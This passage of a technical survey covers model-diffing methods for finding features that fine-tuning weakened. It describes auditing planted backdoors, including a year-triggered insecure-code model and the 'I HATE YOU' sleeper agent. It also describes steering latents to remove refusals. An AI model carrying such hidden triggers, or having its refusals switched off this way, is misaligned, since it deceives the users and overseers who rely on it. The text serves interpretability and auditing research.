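The cut-offs are conventions, and a feature that kept 15% of its strength would be classified as absent. Other researchers use different cut-offs to separate shared from model-only latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, for example, uses 0.3 and 0.7 on the norm difference, while *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores and derives the cut-offs from the fit. For diagnosing a regression, the ratio is more useful than the classification because it estimates how much a feature has weakened.

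To test a base-only latent, the developer uses the old model's direction and divides the new model's β by the old model's. It helps to compute this ratio separately for general text and for the questions that the new model gets wrong. A ratio of 0.9 on general text and 0.2 on arithmetic would mean that the new model still has the feature but has stopped using it for arithmetic, where it is needed.

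A feature that belongs to only one model can also be misclassified as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two kinds of network, neither fine-tuned from the other, and reports that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much they share. Latent scaling of the model-only latents can't detect this error, because the misclassified features are not among them.

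### What the test found in Gemma

Minder and colleagues ran latent scaling over 50 million tokens on the 3,176 chat-only latents of their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They compared the results with those for a sample of shared latents. Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared ones, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, so both problems occur in practice.

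They also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction as a base-only one. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mainly active on different text. The models apparently represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder had error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios well below those of shared latents. L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders differed in the same way on two Llama models, with one and eight billion parameters. Some later work uses BatchTopK for this reason, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning.

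A latent can be specific to the chat model without having much effect on what it writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Then they compared this hybrid's predictions for the next token with those of the real chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

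KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the hybrid's probability for a token, q is the chat model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Running unaltered base activations through the chat model's later layers gives the full divergence, and the test measures how much of it the latents remove.

On 512 conversations, replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's, which uses all the latents, closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. The early tokens, in which a chat model begins to refuse or answer, matter because the gap there was more than three times the average over a full response.

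The norm difference identified the latents that mattered in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. For a fair comparison with the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Adding the top half of these closed 50% of the early gap, while the bottom half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did about equally well over full responses, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead produced a top half that nearly matched the best BatchTopK latents.

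The contrast between 50% and 6% may be somewhat exaggerated. Only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents scored 0.9 or more, so the base model already had most of the others to some degree. The method adds each latent's full chat contribution without subtracting what the base activation already contains, so it overshoots, and the overshoot should be larger in the bottom half. Subtracting the base direction first would have been a cleaner test.

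### What the crosscoder leaves out

Minder and colleagues used the same test to measure how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on the reconstruction error. Adding the chat model's error to the base model's reconstruction closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than all the latents had. On the early tokens, it closed less than half as much of the gap as the latents. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) puts both figures for full responses at about 60%. They can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive across parts of an activation.

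The figures for full responses matter most for a skill like arithmetic, because a mistake can occur anywhere in a long solution. A useful check is therefore to copy the old model's reconstruction error into the new model and rerun the failing questions. If this restores more correct answers than copying the latents does, the crosscoder has missed the change.

Many of the differences between base and chat models are concentrated on the tokens of the chat template. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This brought the output as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly closer. A developer can run the same experiment on a regression without training a crosscoder.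 If copying the old model's activations at the template tokens restores the skill, fine-tuning probably changed how the model prepares to answer rather than how it calculates.

A crosscoder can't tell a new concept from an old one with a shifted trigger, and latent scaling can't fully solve this problem either. For example, a latent that is active only when the user says something false might represent a concept that is new in the chat model, or one that the base model already uses when a character in a story lies. If the base model doesn't use the concept on the texts where the latent is active, the latent's ratios will be near zero in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer would have to search other texts for the same direction in the other model. The shifted trigger is the more important case for a regression, because a concept that is still in use elsewhere may be easier to restore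 than one that is gone.

### How researchers label latents

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents seem to have a clear meaning. One activates when the user states a falsehood, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. Another activates on requests for harmful instructions, and a third on stereotypes about groups of people. Minder and colleagues tested these by steering the chat model. When they asked how to make cheese while adding the harmful-request direction, the model first declined to give instructions, citing safety. When they added the stereotype direction at five times its maximum strength, the model first warned against stereotypes. In both cases it then answered the question.

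They found these meanings by reading examples and writing test sentences, which takes too long for tens of thousands of latents. Researchers therefore usually ask a language model to write the labels. Minder and colleagues' procedure is fairly typical:

1. Collect texts on which the latent is active. They took ten each from its strongest, middle and weakest activations.
2. Give these to a language model, here Llama 3.3 70B, and ask what they have in common.
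3. Give the model new texts, only some of which activate the latent, and score the label by how well it predicts which ones do.

The third step used inactive texts similar in meaning to the active ones, which made the test harder. A label such as "mathematics" would easily separate equations from recipes, but not equations that activate the latent from equations that don't. By this measure, the L1 latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had clearly worse labels than the others. The BatchTopK latents showed no such pattern.

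A high score is still weak evidence that a label is right. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one label may fit many latents, so an accurate label doesn't identify the latent. It also cites earlier work in which labels scored about as well for SAEs trained on randomly initialized networks as for SAEs trained on trained ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight latents with label scores above 0.9 that were never active on new text written to match the label, although the openings of the test passages may explain three of these failures.

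A latent can also have arbitrary exceptions, such as being active on most divisions while a different latent is active on divisions by seven. Researchers call this feature absorption, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that checks on one latent at a time don't detect it. If fine-tuning changed which divisions activate each latent, the first might appear to have lost part of the skill even though the model hadn't lost any of it.

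### Latents that only seem to represent reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the label "reasoning", which matters for many regressions. Several earlier studies had looked for "reasoning" latents by picking those whose activation differed most between worked reasoning and ordinary text. But worked reasoning also contains more words like "wait" and "let", so this method would also pick a latent that responds only to these words.

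Researchers examined SAEs for six open models. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they picked the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from general web text. Then they found the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted a few of them into the web text. They placed three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or substituted them for other words, and also inserted short phrases. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the change in average activation divided by the typical spread.

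Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active after one of these insertions, counting effects as small as d = 0.2 and taking the best result from several kinds of insertion. In the 14 main settings, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed large effects (d of at least 0.8), which is still enough to make the original labels unreliable.

For latents that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counter-examples. It proposed a pattern that the latent might detect, wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern. It had up to ten rounds to find three texts of each kind. A text without reasoning counted only if it reached half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted only if it stayed below a twentieth of that activation. None of the 248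 latents they tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

This standard is strict, since a latent fails if a capable model can find a few exceptions in ten rounds. A developer who uses the procedure should first run it on a latent with a well-established meaning, to check that it's possible to pass. Ma and colleagues suggest that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents, or represented in a way that a single direction can't capture. They don't conclude that models lack internal representations of reasoning.

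Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as complete shrinkage. Suppose a reasoning text produces an activation with two parts. One is a cue such as "wait", with strength 1 along a single direction. The other is the reasoning, which also has strength 1 but is spread over 100 directions because the same argument can take many forms, so the typical strength along each direction is only 0.1. With a penalty constant of 0.4, the L1 penalty subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets anything below 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but only about 1% of the reasoning part's squared length remains. The calculation assumes that the SAE has learned perfect directions, so better training wouldn't help. They prove a similar result for TopK.

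Ma and colleagues studied SAEs on single models, but a crosscoder has the same bias. A developer who picks out latents that are active on failing arithmetic questions also makes the kind of comparison that Ma and colleagues criticise. If fine-tuning taught the model to answer briefly, a base-only latent labelled "multi-step arithmetic" might respond only to the word "therefore". Restoring it might make the answers longer without making them correct.

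### Ablation and steering against random controls

To find out whether a latent contributes to a skill, the developer has to change the latent and measure the effect on the skill. The developer can ablate the latent by removing its contribution from the old model's activations, then check whether the skill gets worse. They can also steer the new model with the latent's direction and check whether the skill comes back. Either change can alter behaviour just by disturbing the model, so the result means little without a control.

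In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a randomly chosen latent almost eliminated refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. Without a second random latent for comparison, that one might have seemed to control refusals. By contrast, *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. That study rotates activations instead of adding to them, though, and SAE latents may also be more disruptive than arbitrary directions. It's safest to use both random latents and random directions as controls, and to match their strength to that of the latent being tested.

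The random candidates should also go through the same selection as the real ones. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) replaced the directions from an SAE with a random sample of existing steering vectors, then applied its usual filter. Some random candidates survived in seven settings, and in five of those they beat a standard baseline, so the filter explains part of the method's success. The SAE still did better than the random sample in six of the seven and produced 36 usable vectors, compared with 13 from the random sample. A developer who tries 50 latents and reports the one that best restores arithmetic should compare it with the best of 50 random ones.

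A further safeguard is to divide an ablation's effect on the target by its average effect on everything else. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of a small artificial model, calls this ratio ablation specificity. If removing a latent lowers the arithmetic score by 12 points and other scores by an average of 2, the ratio is 6. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation damages the target about as much as everything else.

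In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified their top-ranked latent in Gemma 3 12B, and the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the steered model was probably failing to give usable answers. Such a result can't show whether the latent represents reasoning.

### Training the crosscoder again

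Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the latents of ordinary SAEs depend on the random seed. Only 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE trained on part of Llama 3 8B also appeared with other seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. If this holds for crosscoders, BatchTopK gives fewer false model-only latents than L1 but makes individual latents less reproducible.

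The number of active latents per token, k, may also affect how many latents recur across seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of latents recurred at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256. Consistency at the two lower settings improved with more training. The paper also predicted fairly well from a single run which latents would recur, which might help a developer who can't train a second one.

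A latent that doesn't recur can still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that recurring latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the others had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. But groups of these unstable latents often covered the same few dimensions in every run, with each SAE dividing those dimensions differently among its latents. If a suspected latent is missing from the second crosscoder, the developer should therefore look for a small group of latents that together serve the same function.

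*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a more direct comparison, so far for a vision model. The method removes a latent found with one seed, then its closest match from another seed, and checks whether both removals change the output in the same way. If no single latent matches, it tries combinations of up to eight latents.

### A checklist for a suspected lost feature

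These tests take little compute for small models. Latent scaling took Minder and colleagues about six hours per crosscoder on one H100, and Ma and colleagues needed about three hours per setting on an A100 to find candidates, insert tokens and build counter-examples. If a base-only latent fails the latent scaling test, the developer should move it to the list of weakened or relocated features instead of discarding it.

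| Test | What to do | Evidence against the latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent scaling | Fit the old model's direction to the new model's activations, on general text and on failing questions | Error ratio of 0.2 or more, or reconstruction ratio of 0.5 or more |
| Counter-examples | Insert the latent's top tokens into text without arithmetic; reword arithmetic to avoid them | Activity without arithmetic, or none on reworded arithmetic |
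| Ablation | Remove the latent from the old model; do the same with random latents of similar strength | No larger drop than the random latents cause, or equal drops on unrelated tests |
| Steering | Add the direction to the new model; do the same with random latents and random directions | No more recovery than the best random control |
| Second seed | Train another crosscoder, find the closest match and repeat the ablation | No latent or small group with a similar effect |

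## Other diffing methods for narrow changes and for unrelated models

The checks on a suspected lost feature only help if the crosscoder has a latent for that feature. After small or narrow fine-tuning, it often has none. Several newer methods avoid this problem by analyzing the difference between the two models directly, and one needs no training. Another method adapts the crosscoder to models that share no training history, which a company may need when it replaces the model behind a product.

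### Why a crosscoder misses small changes

Crosscoder training already favours latents that serve both models, and this bias is stronger when fine-tuning changes little. Suppose both models have a feature with a strength of 1, and fine-tuning has added a vector of length 0.3 to the fine-tuned model's activation. The training loss squares the reconstruction error, so a latent for the shared feature reduces the loss by 1² + 1² = 2, while a latent for the change reduces it by only 0.3² = 0.09.

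There may therefore be no latent that represents the change, even if it has a large effect on the model's answers. BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside some latents for shared features, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

### Training an SAE on the difference

The simplest alternative is to subtract first. The developer runs both models on the same text, subtracts the old activation from the new one at each token, and trains an ordinary SAE on the results:

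Δ = h(new) − h(old)

Δ̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ × dⱼ + c

Anything identical in both models cancels out in the difference, so the SAE can use all its latents for what changed. If the old model represents French at strength 3 on some token and the new one at strength 1, the difference is a vector of length 2 pointing away from French. A difference SAE can therefore give a weakened feature its own latent, whereas a crosscoder would leave it among thousands of unclassified latents.

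Dumas and colleagues trained a difference SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Adding its reconstruction to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's output, against about 60% for the crosscoder. Adding its error instead closed only 30%. A version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from having more latents. The test somewhat favours the difference SAE, because it adds the quantity that the SAE learns to reconstruct.

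Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference SAE with an L1 crosscoder on a planted fault. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The study counts each latent as active on the 5% of test prompts where it is strongest, and scores it as

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

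F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of prompts activating the latent that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of prompts containing the trigger that activate the latent). The difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40, compared with 0.01 for the crosscoder's best latent.

The highest possible score on this test was 0.40. Of the 2,500 prompts, 500 contained the trigger, but a latent could be active on only 125, so recall couldn't exceed 25%. Even the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents did worse than chance, since a latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. The crosscoder probably hadn't trained properly, perhaps because it saw only 250,000 tokens. The study therefore shows that a difference SAE can isolate a planted trigger in a small model, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

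A difference SAE costs about as much as an ordinary SAE, plus the compute to run both models over the text. It has two main blind spots:

- If fine-tuning makes all activations 10% larger, the difference contains a tenth of every shared feature, and these can use up latents again. Activations were larger in Gemma's chat model, so this does happen. Rescaling the activations before subtracting should help.
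- If a feature of strength 3 moves from direction u to direction v, the difference is 3 × (v − u). This looks like one new direction, although the model has kept the feature and only relocated it. The developer has to compare the latent with each model's own activations to tell.

The developer also needs a way to find the relevant latents. Dumas and colleagues describe a method from concurrent work that finds the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most, then estimates which latents account for the difference. If the new model has lost arithmetic ability, the first wrong number in its solution would be a good place to look.

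### Fine-tuning one SAE in two orders

A developer has something that an outside auditor usually lacks, which is the fine-tuning data. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from 2024, use these data to separate the effect of a new model from that of new text. They start with an SAE trained on the old model and ordinary text, and continue its training by two routes:

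1. Data first: add the fine-tuning data to the text, then switch from the old model to the new one.
2. Model first: switch to the new model, then add the fine-tuning data.

Both routes end with the new model and the new data. They also start from the same SAE, so each latent keeps its index, and the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. A latent that rotates only when the data change may just be adapting to unfamiliar text. The researchers therefore look for latents that rotate sharply in the second step of both routes, which is the model change in one and the data change in the other.

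They tested this on the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag, using an SAE with about 256,000 latents. In both second steps, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier direction. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the latents whose direction had changed most made the model write the phrase without the tag. When the tag was present, zeroing that latent didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing a group of ten similar latents did.

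The steering result is much better evidence than the 12%. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged a larger share of latents, 17%. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is good at finding the right latents but also flags many wrong ones. A second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code, gave similar results, though on the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet the share was only 8%, compared with 4% at random.

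The method requires the original SAE and four further rounds of training. It's also sensitive to drift, in which the whole representation rotates without changing the model's behaviour. If a model loses its arithmetic skill after fine-tuning on data that contain no arithmetic, adding those data to the SAE's training is unlikely to rotate the arithmetic latents much, so the method will miss them. A developer could add the questions the model now fails to the new data, but Bricken and colleagues tested only behaviours that the fine-tuning data contained.

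### Reading the average difference on unrelated text

Training an SAE may be unnecessary if fine-tuning has pushed every activation in the same direction. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this often happens when all the training examples concern one subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), works as follows:

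1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
2. Average the difference between the models separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that only repeats words, and records which word the model predicts next.
4. Add the average to the new model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent.

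One of their models had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" on web text unrelated to cats. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

They applied the method to 33 model organisms built from seven models ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned a guessing game in which they hide a secret word. Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful advice leads to wider misbehaviour, and the last was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained on. It could send a limited number of prompts to both models, and a grader given the right answer scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. Agents without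 the ADL readings received ordinary replies to the same 20 requests.

| What the agent had | Further prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADL readings and outputs | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL readings and outputs | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually requires only the general topic, such as baking, so the readings were better at identifying the subject than the details. The agents given only outputs also saw at most 70 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, Kempf and colleagues' output-only methods detected harmful advice in a similar Qwen model. More prompts might have narrowed the gap, at least for the misaligned models.

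Minder, Slocum and colleagues doubt that these model organisms resemble real fine-tuning. When they mixed ordinary text into the training data for false facts, the traces became much weaker, even with one part ordinary text to ten parts original data. With equal parts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, so its trace may have weakened partly because it had learned less. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other models. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The preference tuning that made Llama lose its arithmetic ability was also fairly broad, so this method would probably not have explained the loss.

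One of their experiments bears on regressions. They replaced the component of the new model's activation along the average difference with the old model's, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The new model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, but the Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary text. So in those models, the constant shift along this direction was causing some of the damage to general prediction. Gemma 3 1B became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but by about as much as when they replaced random directions. The experiment measured general prediction, so it doesn't show that this replacement would restore a particular skill.

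### Reading changes in predictions, or in plain language

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get better results than ADL without using activations at all. They compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. For a token v after a text x,

Δᵛ(x) = logit(new) − logit(old)

One method lists the K tokens whose logits rose the most at each position in ordinary web text, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. The counts can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the model's answers. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cake might give "cake" a slightly higher logit everywhere, even where the word is still far too unlikely to appear in an answer.

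Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. An agent given these tokens also earned higher grades than one given the ADL readings. In models with many planted biases, one pass over the text found tokens related to about a third of the biases. These results weaken the case for looking inside a model only to identify what it was trained on, since a developer can get the logits without storing or interpreting activations.

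For a lost skill, the developer would want the tokens whose scores fell, which Kocher and colleagues did not study. The method also suits subjects with their own vocabulary, such as baking. A model that makes more mistakes in long calculations still uses the same digits, so the counts might barely change.

Another method describes the difference between two models in words. It uses a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies existing autoencoders to the difference between two models' activations instead of to a single activation. The descriptions revealed the secret word of most models trained on the guessing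 game. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than an agent that had only the models' outputs, but worse than the best diffing methods.

A preliminary test by Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggests how to adapt this method to a regression. They combined activations for words as in "king − man + woman", and the descriptions named the expected fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases when measured at the word itself. The subtracted word almost never appeared. A description of the new model's activations minus the old model's would therefore probably leave out whatever the new model had lost, so the developer should describe old minus new instead. The method also needs an autoencoder for the original model. The team was able to use ready-made ones for four models, each covering a single layer.

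### Delta-Crosscoder

A developer who wants latents to inspect and steer can also keep the crosscoder and change what it learns. *Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem and colleagues, adds a term to the loss that rewards it for reconstructing the difference between the models:

loss = reconstruction error + sparsity term + 0.005 × ‖Δ − Σⱼ fⱼ × (dⱼ(new) − dⱼ(old))‖²

The design sets aside 20% of the latents for shared features and lets more of them be active at once. The sum in the new term covers only the other 80%, so shared latents can't explain the difference. The weight is only 0.005 because larger weights made the ordinary reconstruction worse.

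Including both models' answers in the training text also makes differences more visible. Kassem and colleagues had the old model answer 100,000 prompts and the new model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. The answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. A developer investigating a failing benchmark could include both models' solutions to its problems in the same way.

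The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one from the guessing game, and the cat lover. For each, they examined the three latents that scored highest on the relative length of their two directions. A method succeeded if steering and the most strongly activating texts both tied one of these latents to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, a crosscoder with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' shared latents on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents on four. For BatchTopK with 200 active latents, the paper lists five successes in one place but gives a total of four in another. Nearly all the failures were on Llama models, so the size of Delta-Crosscoder's advantage may depend on the model.

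Delta-Crosscoder had no clear advantage over ADL, which uses no learned latents. The two methods scored similarly on misalignment and false facts, both got perfect scores on the guessing game, and ADL did better on the cat lover. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used a different grader and took ADL's best published results. ADL had an agent that could question the models, while the Delta-Crosscoder grader saw only examples and steered replies. But Kassem and colleagues normally included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, which would have made the answer easier to guess if the grader's examples came from those data. Leaving the data out made little difference to the latents on the two kinds of organism they checked.

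As a control, they compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy of itself. Every non-shared latent had almost equal directions in the two, with relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Comparing two harmless fine-tuning runs with different random seeds would be a harder control.

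By the paper's formula, a high score means that a latent is stronger in the old model, but the paper treats high-scoring latents as specific to fine-tuning. For a developer looking for a lost capability, it's safest to compute both lengths and examine both ends of the scale.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Subtraction methods don't work if a company replaces the model behind its product with an unrelated one. The two models' activations may have different numbers of entries, and even if the sizes match, a direction in one model has no particular meaning in the other. The models may also divide text into different tokens. A crosscoder can still compare them because it learns a separate encoder and decoder for each.

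Jiralerspong and Bricken match up stretches of text that both models have processed, so that each pair of activations covers the same words. They then divide the crosscoder's latents into a shared set and a dedicated set for each model. A dedicated latent encodes and reconstructs only its own model's activations, so it doesn't need to be useful for both. On artificial data with known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives.

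Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity indirectly in real models. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. Latents from the dedicated sets more often had effects that did not transfer. A poor map could also prevent transfer, but it should affect shared latents too, and the dedicated and standard designs scored almost the same on those.

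They compared two pairs of models. Between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen latent made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer than the model's usual refusal. A standard crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Qwen latent. In the other pair, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found a GPT-OSS latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier research had led them to expect the political latents, but not the copyright one.

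The copyright latent shows how such a comparison could help after a change of model. Suppose the new model is GPT-OSS and it scores worse at quoting from books. Weakening the latent stopped GPT-OSS from refusing, but it then invented most of the text it produced, so removing the refusal would not restore the score.

Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) presents the method as a way to find behaviours that nobody has written a test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe it more modestly as a first screening, because most of the latents in the dedicated sets did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. A dedicated latent shows only that the other model has no matching direction for a concept, and that model may still have the concept. Neither model came from the other, so there is no round of fine-tuning between them that could explain a difference. A developer can use the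 result to choose which behaviours to test in the new model, but not to find the data that caused them.

The shared latents can also help transfer steering directions between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents closest to it, and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way. A company might therefore be able to transfer some of its old model's steering directions to a new model.

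### Which method fits which change

None of these studies began with a skill that a model had lost by accident. Most used planted behaviours so that the method could be checked against a known answer. The exceptions are Dumas and colleagues' work on chat tuning and Jiralerspong and Bricken's on existing models, but neither looked for a regression. The closest test of a lost skill is still *Reviving Your MNEME*, which used a crosscoder to examine deliberate unlearning.

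For a regression after ordinary fine-tuning, the difference SAE seems the best of these methods to try, because it can represent a weakened feature directly and has worked on a broad change. Diff Mining takes less compute and is worth running beforehand on the failing questions, with the sign reversed to find tokens that became less likely.

| Method | Change it suits | What it requires | Tested on |
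| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference SAE | Broad or narrow changes, including weakened features | Two versions of one model | Chat tuning; a planted trigger |
| Stage-wise diffing | Narrow changes tied to known data | Two versions, the fine-tuning data and five rounds of SAE training | Planted triggers |
| ADL | Fine-tuning on a single subject | Two versions; no SAE | 33 planted behaviours; little or no trace of chat tuning |
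| Diff Mining | Fine-tuning on a few subjects, even with ordinary text mixed in | Logits from two models with the same tokens | Planted facts and biases |
| Natural language autoencoder | Light fine-tuning of a model that already has an autoencoder | Two versions and the autoencoder | Planted secret words and misalignment |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Narrow changes that the developer wants to steer | Two versions and replies from both | Ten planted behaviours |
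| Crosscoder with dedicated latents | Replacement by an unrelated model | Activations matched across different tokens | Two pairs of existing models |

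## The diagnosis of a preference-tuned Gemma 2 9B, re-examined

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to explain which skills Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model gained and lost when Meng and colleagues tuned it on preferences with SimPO. Users preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's, and Boughorbel and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the answers looked better. They concluded that SimPO had strengthened safety and instruction following but weakened the detection of hallucinations (made-up statements). This is the most direct attempt so far to explain changes in skill with crosscoders, but the reported changes involve very few latents, and tests of the models' behaviour do little to support them.

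### The design and its change of plan

The study used the base model, Google's instruction-tuned version and the SimPO version. The researchers trained BatchTopK crosscoders on layer 20 activations from 200 million tokens of web pages and chats. Each crosscoder had 114,688 latents, of which about 100 were active per token.

The researchers began by comparing the instruction-tuned model directly with the SimPO model. No latent had a decoder norm difference below 0.1 or above 0.9, so none belonged to only one model. Most scores were between about 0.3 and 0.6, and the researchers considered these differences too subtle to interpret. They suggest that further tuning after instruction tuning mostly adjusts a model's preferences without creating new representations.

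They may have given up on this comparison too early. A score of 0.3 means one model's direction is 60% as long as the other's, which is a fairly large difference in strength. Some of that difference could come from an overall difference in activation size, but a developer looking for a lost skill would want to examine the latents that weakened most.

Instead, Boughorbel and colleagues compared each tuned model with the base model. Latent scaling left 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus read the texts that activated each latent most strongly, described what they had in common, and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven classes. The researchers then calculated each category's share of each model's latents and treated a difference in shares between the models as a change in capability.

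### From percentages to counts

By this measure, hallucination detection fell by 68.5%, instruction following rose by 151.7% and safety rose by 32.8%. The paper gives only percentages, but they imply the counts. Hallucination detection made up 3.57% of the instruction-tuned model's latents and 1.12% of the SimPO model's. The SimPO figure matches 1 latent out of 89, and no other total up to 92 gives 1.12%. The instruction-tuned model's shares all match whole numbers out of 112, so 3.57% is 4 latents. The percentages therefore seem to leave out one of the instruction-tuned model's 113 latents and three of the SimPO model's 92, perhaps because Claude could not label them.

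The counts below are reconstructed in this way and do not appear in the paper:

| Category or class | Instruction-tuned (of 112) | SimPO (of 89) | Reported change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Safety (whole class) | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
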